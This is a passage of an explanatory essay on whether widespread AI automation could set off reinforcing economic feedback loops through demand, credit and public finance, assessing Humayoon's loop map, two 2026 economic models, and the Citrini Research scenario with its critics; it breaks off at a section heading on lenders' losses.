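# Reinforcing feedback loops and systemic risk from broad AI adoption

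## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Businesses and public bodies are using artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to be paid to do, such as answering customers, writing code and processing claims. Much of the literature on the dangers of AI concerns misuse, or systems that fail or escape control. A smaller body of work concerns what could go wrong even if the systems work well. On this view, each firm that automates has a sound reason to do so, but the combined effects weaken household spending, credit, tax revenue and the supply of skilled people, and some of those effects push firms to automate further. Proponents also argue that each of these problems uses up the money, expertise and political support needed to fix the others, so a country might be able to solve any one of them but not all of them together.

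### Loops, stocks and gain

The vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that influence one another over time. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains, such as savings, skilled staff or public trust. Its level depends on what flows in and out. For example, a health service that trains 500 nurses a year but loses 600 has a shrinking stock of nurses, even if 500 is a record.

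In a reinforcing loop, a change has effects that cause further change in the same direction. In a bank run, for example, withdrawals make other depositors nervous, so they withdraw their money too. In a balancing loop, the effects push against the original change. For example, when layoffs cut incomes, unemployment benefit payments rise and replace part of the lost income.

Loop gain is the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the original change. Suppose a round of automation takes 1 billion euros out of household spending, and the firms that lose those sales respond with cuts that take out another 0.8 billion. The gain is 0.8. The next trip returns 0.64 billion, the one after that 0.512 billion, and the total loss approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 billion. With a gain of 1.1, each return is larger than the last. After ten trips the latest return is about 2.6 billion and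 the running total about 18.5 billion. The growth continues until something lowers the gain, which happens at the latest when firms run out of staff to cut.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still do a lot of damage, since a gain of 0.9 multiplies a shock by ten and 0.95 by twenty. Balancing loops matter because small changes in a gain close to 1 have large effects. If benefits offset 0.3 of the change on each trip around the runaway loop, its gain of 1.1 falls to a net gain of 0.8, and the shock levels off at five times its original size. If the fund that pays for the benefits runs out of money, the net gain returns to 1.1, even though the original loop has not changed.

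Gain measures change per trip around the loop, so working out the speed also requires the delay, the time each trip takes. At a gain of 1.1, the returning change doubles in a little over seven trips. That is less than two years if a trip takes three months, and more than seven years if it takes a year. Delay also matters in balancing loops, because by the time late help arrives, the problem is larger than the one it was designed for.

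Engineers call a reinforcing loop positive feedback and a balancing loop negative feedback, whether the result is good or bad. Popular writing often reverses the terms. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, retelling a scenario by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes layoffs that reduce demand and so force more investment in AI. It calls this a "negative feedback loop", though the loop is positive in the technical sense.

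### Harm without a malfunction

A corrective resource is a stock that a society draws on to stop or reverse harm. Examples include fiscal room (a government's ability to spend or borrow without bringing on a crisis), working credit markets, expertise and political support. The benefit fund in the arithmetic above was another, and the balancing loop stopped when the fund ran out.

Systemic risk has several meanings. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes it as a critical but undertheorised problem for AI, and draws on finance, complex systems theory and cybersecurity for a framework. Here the term means only harm from interactions between parts that each work as intended. The software does what its buyer wanted, the buyer's costs fall, and the bank applies its lending rules correctly, but the outcome is still bad.

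This differs from contagion, in which an initial failure spreads to others. When a bank fails, its creditors take losses, and some of them may fail too. Contagion could well occur late in the AI scenario, among lenders for instance, but the scenario can begin without it.

A common shock is one cause that hits many parts of a system at once. It is harder to distinguish from the feedback loops in the argument, because AI adoption is a single cause that affects workers, lenders and treasuries at the same time. The Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre that studies interacting global crises, distinguishes slow stresses, which build up vulnerability over long periods, from triggers, the largely unpredictable events that turn vulnerability into crisis. It also maps how a common stress can affect several systems. AI adoption would be a stress of this kind, so if jobs, credit and tax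 revenue all worsened in the same few years, that alone would not show that any of them was making the others worse.

An externality is a cost that falls on others, and it need not feed back. Smoke from a factory dirties the neighbors' washing, but the dirty washing does not make the factory produce more smoke. When a firm cuts its wage bill, other firms lose some sales. This loss is called a demand externality because the first firm does not bear it. It becomes part of a reinforcing loop only if the lost sales lead firms to automate more than they otherwise would have.

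### Humayoon's nine loops

Jaffar Humayoon combined these pieces in the working paper *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (2025), which he summarised on Futurium, a European Commission website. He starts from displacement, the loss of paid work to automation. He distinguishes active displacement, in which firms eliminate posts, from passive displacement, in which they never create posts they would once have created and which therefore does not appear in layoff figures. From there he traces nine numbered elements, given here with the indicators he proposes for each.

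| Element | Course of events | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Corporate automation | Firms automate; wages, spending and revenue fall; firms automate more | Wage share of GDP; revenue per employee against median wage growth |
| L2 Financial cascade | Households and businesses borrow to cover lost income; defaults rise; credit contracts | Household debt and consumer credit, each relative to income |
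| L3 Institutional erosion | Tax revenue falls; the state loses skilled staff; services, trust and the will to reform decline | Response of tax revenue to GDP; competitiveness of public pay |
| L4 Global dependency | Countries without their own AI pay foreign providers; reserves drain; switching becomes costlier | None |
| L5 Rote conditioning | Schools teach procedure; AI takes over procedural work; graduates do not fit the jobs that remain | None |
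| L6 Cognitive stratification | Work demands more judgement; entry-level posts disappear; income concentrates at the top | None |
| L7 Recovery tool destruction | A state of the system: the primary loops run in the same narrow window and drain one another's remedies | None |
| L8 Energy constraint | AI raises energy demand and costs; squeezed firms automate further | Energy share of production costs |
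| L9 Institutional distraction | Governments treat symptoms; attention runs out; the other loops continue | None |

The argument depends mostly on L7, which Humayoon notes is not a causal loop in the same sense as L1 to L6. L7 is a condition that the other loops may or may not reach. Some of the other entries, at least as he summarises them, are chains rather than loops. L5 runs from schools to graduates and ends there. Only his list of interactions gives it a return path, in which the people who gain from stratification keep rote schooling in place for the majority, so L5 and L6 together form one loop.

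That list introduces coupling, the effect of one loop on the strength of another or on the resource needed to correct that other loop. Besides the schooling pair, Humayoon names three couplings. In the first, falling incomes add to household debt, and tight credit then pushes struggling firms to automate. In the second, a financial crisis creates a fiscal emergency, and financial stress compounds because the government is paralysed. In the third, concentrated wealth shapes public debate, and the concentration goes unaddressed because the debate is distracted. Each is plausible, but the summary doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are.

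The paper has modest standing. It appears on Futurium's exchange platform, where users can post their own work. The European Commission's *Welcome to the Community Exchange Platform!* says staff may change a post's tags but will never edit its content, so appearing there does not imply endorsement. The summary mentions no journal, reviewer or research institution, and it refers readers to the author for the mathematical modelling, the matrix of vulnerabilities and the country profiles. Humayoon labels his indicators "directionality only". They cover four of the nine elements, plus a ratio of consumption tax revenue to the spending needed to support demand. He does not estimate any gain, delay or threshold. In a comment dated 27 May 2026, he wrote that he was still finalising a working paper with additions for individual countries.

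In the same exchange of comments, a reader named Remy Wehrung objected that Europe's reliance on taxing labour, its slow administrations and its fragmented funding for innovation all predate AI, and that AI accelerates these weaknesses but did not create them. Humayoon agreed. Some corrective resources may therefore be declining for reasons that have little to do with automation, so a measured decline in any one of them does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

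The paper is therefore a synthesis, arranging claims whose support has to come from other work. Some of that work is formal. For example, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) builds a macro-financial stress test in which AI-generated abundance exists alongside too little demand.

### An earlier map with seven loops

Another Futurium post, *Seven Feedback Loops*, appears to be an earlier version of the same map. Its latest dated reference is from September 2025. It uses a Current Reality Tree, a diagram that traces unwanted effects back to a root cause. The root cause in this one is an explosion of AI productivity.

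Its text names no author, and the evidence that Humayoon wrote it is circumstantial. The institutional erosion, global dependency and cognitive stratification loops appear under the same names in both. The seven-loop post directs readers to "AI Futures", the title of both Humayoon's podcast and an unsigned Futurium white paper. The post also sorts jobs into "tiers" without explaining them. Another unsigned post, *Rebuilding the Foundations for the AI Age*, explains the tiers as a ranking of ways of thinking, from reactive habit (tier 1) to the integration of innovation, ethics and foresight (tier 5). The podcast episode *Rebuilding education for the AI Age*, which carries Humayoon's name, has a similar ranking from procedural to "paradigm" thinking. These similarities could mean that Humayoon wrote the post, but a collaborator or someone borrowing the ideas could also have written it, so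 the authorship remains unconfirmed.

The two maps differ on L7. In *Seven Feedback Loops*, L7 is time compression, in which AI advances exponentially, institutions adapt slowly, and every other loop speeds up. Humayoon's summary explicitly denies that the speed of individual loops is the central danger and replaces it with the consumption of corrective resources. This changes the argument, because slowing adoption would be enough if speed were the whole problem, but a depleted resource has to be rebuilt even after adoption slows.

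*Seven Feedback Loops* also gives odds for four scenarios, which the later summary omits. It puts managed disruption at 60 per cent, accelerated disruption with a possible recession of two to three years at 25 per cent, a systemic cascade, in which several loops activate at once and overwhelm the institutions that should respond, at 10 per cent, and a plateau in AI development at 5 per cent. No model, survey or historical frequency supports the 10 per cent figure, so it is best read as a guess. The thresholds are no better supported. For example, consumer spending capacity reaches its danger point when incomes fall "below economic sustainability levels", which restates the question of how far incomes must fall. The headline count of 77,999 jobs lost to AI in 2025 comes with a rate of 491 a day, which implies that the count covers about 159 days, less than half the year.

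*Systemic Risk in the AI Age*, which calls itself a worst-case stress simulation, makes a more extreme argument. In a passage on "mathematical inevitability", it treats adoption as inevitable because AI does cognitive work at a thousandth of the cost of human labor, although its customer-service figures of $0.03 a minute for AI and $3 for a human give a hundredth. Either ratio would make adoption attractive to a firm, but has no bearing on whether the lost wages lead to further job cuts or whether governments can respond. Humayoon disclaims inevitability and describes conditions under which erosion becomes plausible, and only this conditional version can be tested.

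### The five premises

Humayoon does not number his premises. Reduced to what the conclusion needs, there are five:

1. Firms that automate for sound private reasons harm others, and the harm feeds back into more automation.
2. Similar loops run through credit, public finance, politics and expertise.
3. Each loop drains resources that a society needs to correct the others.
4. The loops run strongly within the same period, which is co-activation.
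5. Governments practise sequential correction, dealing with one loop at a time and starting on the next when the last is under control, and this is slower than the drain.

The claim about automation describes what drives the feedback loop, and its supporters state it conditionally. The white paper *AI Futures* argues that automation lowers both costs and wage income, and that demand weakens unless the returns reach households on a large scale. They could do so through new jobs, dividends or transfers. How much would reach households this way is an empirical question, and models of competing firms can help determine whether lost sales make further automation attractive.

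The argument extends to credit, public finance, politics and expertise partly by analogy, and the extension could hold for some of these and fail for others. Falling wages shrink the tax base as a matter of accounting, but the claim that poor public services destroy the will to reform is a hypothesis about voters, who sometimes respond to bad services by demanding better ones.

The argument differs from ordinary worries about automation in claiming that the feedback loops drain the resources needed to correct them. Humayoon's main example is what he calls the redistribution paradox, in which a universal basic income, a robot tax and public employment all need taxable revenue, which shrinks as wages fall. This is persuasive for a state that relies on taxes on wages and consumption. It is much less persuasive for one that can tax profits and capital effectively, since income that leaves wages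 does not necessarily leave the country. Humayoon accepts this when he recommends moving the tax base towards capital and wealth. But he goes too far in concluding that the system fails because resources are destroyed and not because the loops are strong. A loop with a gain of 0.2 amplifies a shock of 1 to only 1.25, so it will drain few resources.

Co-activation matters because stocks can refill, but only over time. A treasury that has paid for one crisis may recover its fiscal room before a second crisis ten years later, but it will not if the second comes within a year.

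Humayoon contrasts AI adoption, which takes quarters to years, with institutional adaptation, which takes years to decades. This treats institutional adaptation as more uniform than it is. A central bank can change interest rates in a day, while a school reform takes a decade or more to reach the workforce, so only some loops have fast remedies. Governments can also attempt parallel correction, which means acting on several loops at once with a separate instrument for each, if they have the staff and the votes.

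### What a causal diagram can and cannot show

The nine loops and the seven are both causal diagrams, in which arrows marked plus or minus connect variables. A plus sign means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. In L1, more automation lowers wages (minus), lower wages reduce spending (plus), lower spending reduces revenue (plus), and lower revenue leads firms to automate more (minus). L1 has two minus signs, so it is a reinforcing loop.

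The sign of that last arrow is uncertain. A firm whose sales are falling may automate to save money, but it may also put off buying new systems because it cannot afford them. In the second case the sign is plus, the circle has a single minus, and the same four variables form a balancing loop. Such diagrams are useful mainly because drawing them exposes questions like this one.

The diagram does not show how strong the links are. A loop's gain is the product of the strengths of its links, so a long loop has a high gain only if every link is strong. If each of the four links in L1 passed on 90 per cent of the change it received, the gain would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, and a shock of 1 would grow to a total of 2.9. At 80 per cent per link, the gain would be 0.41 and the total 1.7. The diagram would look the same in both cases, and also if the loop ran away. It does not show delays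 either, so nobody can tell from it whether two loops would peak in the same year or twenty years apart. The diagram therefore cannot settle questions about co-activation or whether drain would outpace correction.

All of Humayoon's loops push towards further harm because his podcast series, *AI Futures*, assumes full-scale adoption and holds everything else constant, with no new laws and no basic income. This is legitimate as a thought experiment, but it excludes balancing loops by assumption. Some readers of the Citrini scenario made a related complaint, as The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. They argued that rapidly falling prices would leave consumers better off and counterbalance the disruption, and they doubted that profit margins could keep growing while households spent less. Online commenters are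 a weak authority, but they describe a plausible balancing link, in which cheaper production lowers prices, a given wage buys more, and sales hold up better than L1 implies.

Humayoon's indicators would not establish the loop's gain on their own, because most of them measure levels. A falling wage share is compatible with a gain of either 0.3 or 1.1. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to trace a given loss of wages through the loop and measure how much further automation it causes and how long that takes.

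## How one firm's automation can shrink the market for all

An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with software keeps all the savings on wages, but other firms bear most of the sales lost when those workers spend less. Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this demand externality leads firms to automate more.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector with N identical firms. At the start, people fill all of each firm's task positions at a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Integration gets harder as a firm automates more tasks. Once it has automated a share α of them, the next one costs an extra kα to integrate, where k is the amount of friction.

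A displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage w, called the income replacement rate, through a new job, benefits or other income. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods, and in the basic version owners spend nothing on them. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The N identical firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

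Each firm automates until the cost of integrating the next task, kα, equals the firm's gain from it, s − ℓ/N. If the firms could agree on a common rate that maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole loss, ℓ, and stop at kα = s − ℓ. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

In the authors' illustration there are seven firms, with c = 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and k = 1. With the wage set at 1, automating a task saves 0.70 and removes 0.35 from sales, of which the firm itself loses 0.05. Per task position, the results are:

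| | No automation | Highest joint profit | What firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Saving on wages, net of AI cost | 0 | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Lost sales | 0 | 0.123 | 0.228 |
| Integration cost | 0 | 0.061 | 0.211 |
| Change in profit | 0 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Workers' income, including replacement | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

Firms go past 35 per cent because most of the lost sales fall on their rivals. Automating the task at the halfway mark saves a firm 0.70 but costs it 0.50 in integration and 0.05 in lost sales, so it gains 0.15. Its six rivals lose 0.30 between them, leaving the seven firms together 0.15 worse off.

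The more competitors there are, the further automation exceeds the rate that maximises their joint profit. A monopolist stops at that rate, 35 per cent, because it bears the whole loss from the shrinking market. Two firms would reach 52.5 per cent, and a very large number would approach 70 per cent.

The result also depends on η. If displaced workers recover their whole wage (η = 1), sales don't fall, and firms automate 70 per cent of tasks, which also maximises their joint profit. If displaced workers move into better-paid work, automation adds to sales, but each firm captures only a seventh of the gain, so firms automate too little. At η = 1.2, for example, they would automate about 71 per cent of tasks, when 80 per cent would maximise joint profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η below 1 is realistic, because research on past layoffs has found large and lasting earnings losses.

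### Why the trap is not a loop

In this model a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the other six firms automate 65 per cent of their tasks, which lowers the seventh firm's sales by 0.195 per position whatever it does. If the seventh keeps all its staff, it ends up 0.195 behind. If it also automates 65 per cent, it ends up 0.016 ahead, a gain of 0.211 over keeping its staff. The gain would be the same if its rivals had automated nothing. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and because automating is one here, a promise among firms to hold back wouldn't last.

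It also means that falling sales cause no further automation, so the loop gain is zero. In Humayoon's loop L1, by contrast, lower revenue leads firms to automate more. Here, firms automate more than is good for them as a group and then stop. The paper therefore supports the claim that automation harms other firms, but not the claim that this harm leads to more automation.

Some of the extensions contain balancing loops. In one, wages fall as automation spreads, so people become cheaper relative to AI and firms automate less. In another, AI produces more per task than a person, which gives firms an extra reason to automate because the firm with the most output wins the largest share of customers' spending, but that share is worth less if total spending falls. The authors expect "reinforcing demand spirals" in an economy with several sectors, though they don't model them. They also write that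 all the extensions they list point towards a larger problem, but one of them, the rise in η as people retrain, points towards a smaller one.

Without integration costs, every firm can automate everything and regret it only if the lost sales exceed the cost saving, because otherwise full automation doesn't reduce their joint profit. With the λ and η of the example, AI would have to cost more than 65 per cent of the wage. At 30 per cent, the seven firms would choose full automation even if they decided together, so cheaper AI removes this version of the trap. With integration costs, a change in the price of AI moves the rate firms choose and the rate that is best for them jointly by the same amount. If c rose to 0.50, firms would automate 45 per cent of tasks when 15 per cent would be best for them jointly, and the gap would still be 30 points. The paper's claim that "better" AI makes the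 problem worse rests on higher output per task, not on lower cost.

### Who gets the goods

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation is pure waste, leaving both workers and owners worse off than if firms jointly limited automation. This claim is weaker than it looks because output is fixed in their basic model. Every task yields one unit whether a person or a machine does it, and the price falls until everything sells.

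Suppose each of the seven firms has one position and outside spending is 10, the figure the authors use. If no firm automates, the seven units sell for about 1.93 each, with workers buying 1.8 units and outside buyers 5.2. If firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, the price drops to 1.70, and workers buy 1.1 units and outside buyers 5.9. All seven units still sell, but displaced workers get less and outside buyers get more. Someone who has kept a job can buy about 13 per cent more of the sector's goods with the same wage.

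The paper's welfare measure adds up the money incomes of workers and owners. It leaves out the outside buyers and ignores that each unit of money now buys more. The paper acknowledges that a measure in money terms understates the real gains when AI raises output, but the measure has the same defect in the basic model. The paper's benchmark is also odd, because the rate that maximises joint profit is the one a cartel would choose, and cartels generally prefer high prices.

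Over-automation could still be wasteful in real terms, for another reason. Each automated task uses AI services costing 0.30, plus some integration effort, and frees one worker. If all the replaced income comes from new work, and the worker now produces something worth 0.30, that output only offsets the AI services. Society loses the integration effort, and even 35 per cent automation would be too much. If the worker finds work as productive as the old job, 70 per cent is right. This leaves out any value the worker places on free time. The waste would come from idle or underused people, and it would occur even under a monopoly, where the paper's externality disappears.

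A fall in spending becomes a recession only if weaker sales lead firms to produce less or employ fewer people.

### The reverse big push

In development economics, a "big push" is a situation in which a modern factory loses money on its own but makes money if many others open too, because their workers become its customers. Banerjee and Wang (2026) turn this around in *The Reverse Big Push*. In their model, keeping staff is profitable if many other firms keep theirs, because each firm's wages help to support the others' sales.

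In one model of a local service economy, firms such as law offices and design studios can either keep their full team and use AI to support it, or replace a share d of the team with AI rented by usage. An automated firm pays for AI only when customers arrive, while a staffed firm has to pay its team even when business is slow. But the staffed firm earns more from each extra customer, because people can customise the work, check it and take responsibility for it. Keeping the full team is therefore worth the cost only if the market is large enough.

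Renting also partly resolves an earlier doubt about L1, that a firm with falling sales might be unable to afford new systems. A firm that can rent AI by the month needs little money up front.

In the paper's central example, the payroll of a full team is set at 1. When every firm keeps its staff, the local market is worth 2.61. A staffed firm earns 0.15 more per unit of market than an automated one, so keeping staff brings in an extra 0.15 × 2.61, or about 0.392. If AI could replace 37.5 per cent of the team, automating would save 0.375, which is less than 0.392, so the firm keeps its staff.

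If all the other firms have automated, the market shrinks by 0.61 × 0.375, to about 2.38, because local workers would have spent 0.61 of each unit of lost payroll on local services. The benefit of keeping staff falls to 0.357, less than the 0.375 the remaining firm would save by automating, so it automates too. Both outcomes, with all firms staffed or all automated, are therefore self-sustaining. The tipping point between them is where 51.9 per cent of firms keep their staff and the two choices are equally profitable. If firms look only at current profit, automated firms rebuild their teams when they next reorganise if the share is above that point, and staffed firms automate if it is below. This strategic complementarity creates a reinforcing loop, which the layoff trap lacks.

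As firms automate, wages fall, which has opposing effects on the incentive to automate further. Staff become cheaper to keep, but lower wages also reduce spending. Banerjee and Wang show that automation still encourages more automation if the loss of wage-financed spending, multiplied by the extra that staffed firms earn from that spending, exceeds the fall in the cost of a team. This condition always holds when wages are fixed.

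Expectations also matter, because a firm can reorganise only occasionally and has to guess what the market will be worth until its next opportunity. If it expects others to automate, it may automate while the market is still large, and its expectation comes true when other firms follow. The same economy with the same workforce could also recover if firms expected others to hire. Expectations have less influence on the outcome when switching costs more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that firms reorganise about once a year and discount future profits at 5 per cent. In the central case with fixed wages, either expectation can then come true from most starting points if switching is free. If the combined cost of replacing a team and later rebuilding it exceeds about a third of a year's payroll, no starting point allows both outcomes.

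### How strong the loop might be

Both outcomes are possible only in a narrow range. In the central case, AI must be able to replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. Every firm keeps its staff below that range and automates above it. The range is 18.7 to 19.4 per cent with weaker feedback and 55.1 to 63.0 per cent with stronger feedback. Flexible wages narrow the range further. If wages fall by about 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in employment, the central range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2.

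Banerjee and Wang call these figures an illustration, not a structural estimate. The market size comes from US census data on professional services, where receipts were about 2.61 times payroll. The 0.61 comes from research on how many other local jobs each job supports. The extra 0.15 that a staffed firm earns has the least support because it is an assumption based loosely on the general level of firms' markups.

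The mechanism matters even if the range is narrow, because AI's capability keeps changing and could pass through it. In the paper's central case, AI able to replace 16 per cent of a team leaves staffing as the only stable outcome, while at 42 per cent automation is the better choice for a firm even in a fully staffed market. While capability is between those levels, small shocks and expectations could decide the result. Automation could also begin in services where AI earns more from a growing market than people do, and the lost wages could then tip other services into automating, even where the case for it is weaker.

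The bigger problem with the sharp tipping point is that it assumes identical firms. Real firms have different costs of keeping a team, so they wouldn't all switch at once. The paper's extension to such firms allows a rough estimate of the loop gain. With the central numbers and fixed wages, if another 10 per cent of firms automate, the benefit of keeping staff falls by about 0.34 per cent of payroll for everyone else. If firms' costs of keeping a team are spread evenly over a range equal to 10 per cent of payroll, about 3.4 per cent of firms switch in response to that first 10 per cent. That is a gain of 0.34, and the loop makes the original change about 1.5 times as large. The gain would exceed 1 only if firms were so alike that their costs spanned less than 3.4 per cent of payroll.

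With the paper's stronger feedback, the same 10 per cent spread gives a gain of about 0.85, and the loop multiplies a shock by between six and seven. The paper's numbers are therefore consistent with either modest or serious amplification.

This analysis applies to a local economy in which the firms' owners and the distant AI supplier spend their extra income elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for a town, but in a large country more of that money returns as spending in the same economy. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad may be more like the town, at least in the short run.

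### The Citrini scenario

The demand argument reached a much wider public before either paper appeared. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, written as a memo from June 2028, after unemployment had reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index had fallen 38 per cent from its peak. In the memo, companies lay off white-collar workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers then spend less, which shrinks other companies' margins and leads them to buy more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake". Citrini Research calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

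In the memo's example, a company that spent 100 million dollars a year on employees and 5 million on AI now spends 70 million and 20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by 15 million. This explains how AI spending could keep growing in a weak economy. As with the reverse big push, it depends on AI replacing a running cost without a large investment by the user.

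Other numbers in the memo fit together less well. It states that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary consumer spending by 3 to 4 per cent, and that white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of such spending. If 2 per cent of these workers stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5 per cent. For the fall to reach 3 to 4 per cent, the people who lose their jobs must be unusually heavy spenders, or those who keep their jobs must cut back out of fear. The memo describes both effects but does not show that they are large enough.

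Share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a newsletter post, reported that IBM fell about 13 per cent that day, although a one-day fall can have several causes. The reaction shows only that investors took the scenario seriously. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, is also an investor, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had recently claimed a gain of more than 200 per cent on his portfolio since May 2023.

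The best-known reply also came from inside the market, from Citadel Securities (2026), a market-maker, meaning that it earns money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. Frank Flight wrote the note, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. According to its small print, the note isn't investment research. Citadel Securities was not a neutral observer, though it's hard to tell whether a market-maker would profit more from calm or from panic.

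Flight says new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Flight also argues that replacing white-collar work on a large scale would need far more computing power, which would push up its price until people became the cheaper option for some tasks. That would be the kind of balancing loop the memo says doesn't exist. Its strength depends on how fast suppliers can build data centres and power plants. The S-curve is less reassuring, because it rules out endless acceleration without showing how high adoption will go before it flattens.

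### The accounting objection

Flight's main objection is about accounting. The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. In those accounts, total output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of those must rise too, so output can't grow while total spending collapses.

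The objection is correct, and it refutes Ghost GDP taken literally. But the identity can't rule out a recession, because it holds in every recession, as output falls along with spending. The memo also doesn't contradict the identity throughout. Output grows early in the scenario, but by mid-2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row.

To be consistent, the argument has to separate what an economy could produce from what it does produce. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households buy 70 and businesses, government and foreigners buy 30. AI raises what it could produce to 110, but households lose wages and buy only 65. If firms spend 10 more on data centres, GDP rises to 105 even though households consume less. If they don't, firms can sell only 95, so they cut production to that level, 15 below what the economy could produce.

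Fornaro and Wolf (2026) build a formal model of the second case in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Automation raises potential output, but it also moves income away from workers, who spend a large part of what they earn, so demand can fall short and cause a slump. They also find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, though it faces difficulties. Lower interest rates can raise demand by getting someone to build a house, for example, even if they don't bring back a product manager's job. Citrini Research missed this distinction when it argued that rate cuts wouldn't help because they can't make people competitive with AI again.

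Citadel Securities understates the risk. Its conditions for a lasting collapse in demand include near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Conditions that extreme may be necessary for a permanent collapse, but much milder ones could cause a slump of a few years that damages banks and public budgets.

Some commentators have defended the scenario by citing Engels' pause, a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when Britain's output per head rose while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Allen, the economist who named it, believes a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. The precedent supports the fear that workers might not share in the gains for decades, but it doesn't support the fear of a spiral, because output kept growing.

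### Where the lost spending could come back

Whether demand falls short depends on what happens to the money firms no longer pay in wages. In Citrini's example, payroll falls by $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the rest goes to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to Citrini's memo, the economist Brian Albrecht argues more generally that one person's lost revenue becomes someone else's cost saving. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* likewise describes the scenario as one in which AI destroys jobs and margins, and nobody replaces the jobs or buys anything outside the sector.

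Owners spend some of their profits and invest some, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for in an extension. If owners in the worked example spent half their profits on the sector's goods, firms would automate about 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65, still far above 35. In the extension, the money that firms pay for AI and integration still never returns to the sector as spending. That may be accurate for one industry, but in the economy as a whole, the same money pays electricians, chip makers and software engineers.

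The financial system usually lends out profits that owners neither spend nor invest directly. A shortfall in spending arises if borrowers don't want that money at the going interest rate. That hardly fits early 2026, when AI companies were building data centres as fast as they could and Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 650 billion dollars, or 2 per cent of US GDP. It would better fit a later period when construction had slowed but job losses hadn't.

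Falling prices also help, since they make existing incomes go further. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there isn't one, because rapid progress would bring new goods that people badly want to buy, so they wouldn't just hold on to their money. This is a good reason to expect people with money to spend it, but new goods don't replace the income of people who have lost their wages.

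The political commentator Josh Barro takes a similar line in *Good Things Are Good*, where he finds it hard to see why too much productivity growth would cause a crash. The economist Brad DeLong, commenting on Barro's reply, added that nothing in the memo explains why gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. DeLong would be right if AI did raise most people's real incomes, but the two sides disagree about whether it would.

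Re-employment affects the reverse big push more than any other factor here. Banerjee and Wang model it by assuming that displaced workers quickly recover part of their lost earnings in other local jobs. In the central example, where AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team, the tipping point is 51.9 per cent of firms keeping their staff if workers recover none of those earnings. It drops to about 36 per cent if they recover a quarter and about 4 per cent if they recover half. If they recover more than about 52 per cent, the automated outcome can no longer sustain itself, and firms go back to hiring.

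Citrini's memo imagines a product manager who loses her job paying 180,000 dollars a year and, after six months of searching, drives for Uber for 45,000, a quarter of her old pay. In this scenario, people like her also push down the wages of existing drivers. One invented example can't represent a whole workforce, though. Krugman (2026), in the outline of a longer essay on technology and jobs, warns against predicting overall employment from job losses in particular industries, since people who leave one industry can find work in another.

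New kinds of work have made up for lost jobs after earlier waves of automation. Citrini Research argues that AI is different because it keeps getting better at the tasks that displaced workers would move to. Citadel Securities responds that much work is physical, relational or supervisory and would be costly to automate. Both could be right at different times, depending on how quickly AI improves at that work. Research cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas finds that new tasks have tended to stabilise employment, but that over the past four decades displacement has intensified and the creation of new work hasn't always kept pace.

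How quickly laid-off workers find new jobs matters as much as how many jobs there eventually are. If a worker takes three years to find an equally good job, the café near her old office has weaker sales for those three years, and its owner has to make decisions about staff before sales recover.

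## How lost wages could reach lenders and return as job cuts

The owner of a café that has lost its office customers may have a business loan, and some of those former customers have mortgages. If the owner or the customers miss payments, their lenders lose money and become less willing to lend. Some firms that can't borrow, or can borrow only at higher rates, then cut staff to save money. Humayoon lists this loop as L2, the financial cascade.

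L2 doesn't depend on the weakest arrow in L1, which requires firms to respond to trouble by automating. A household loses its wages whether the employer replaces the worker with software or closes the office. L2 is therefore easier to complete, but once running it works much like the credit side of an ordinary recession, for which central banks and regulators already have tools.

### From lost pay to lenders' losses

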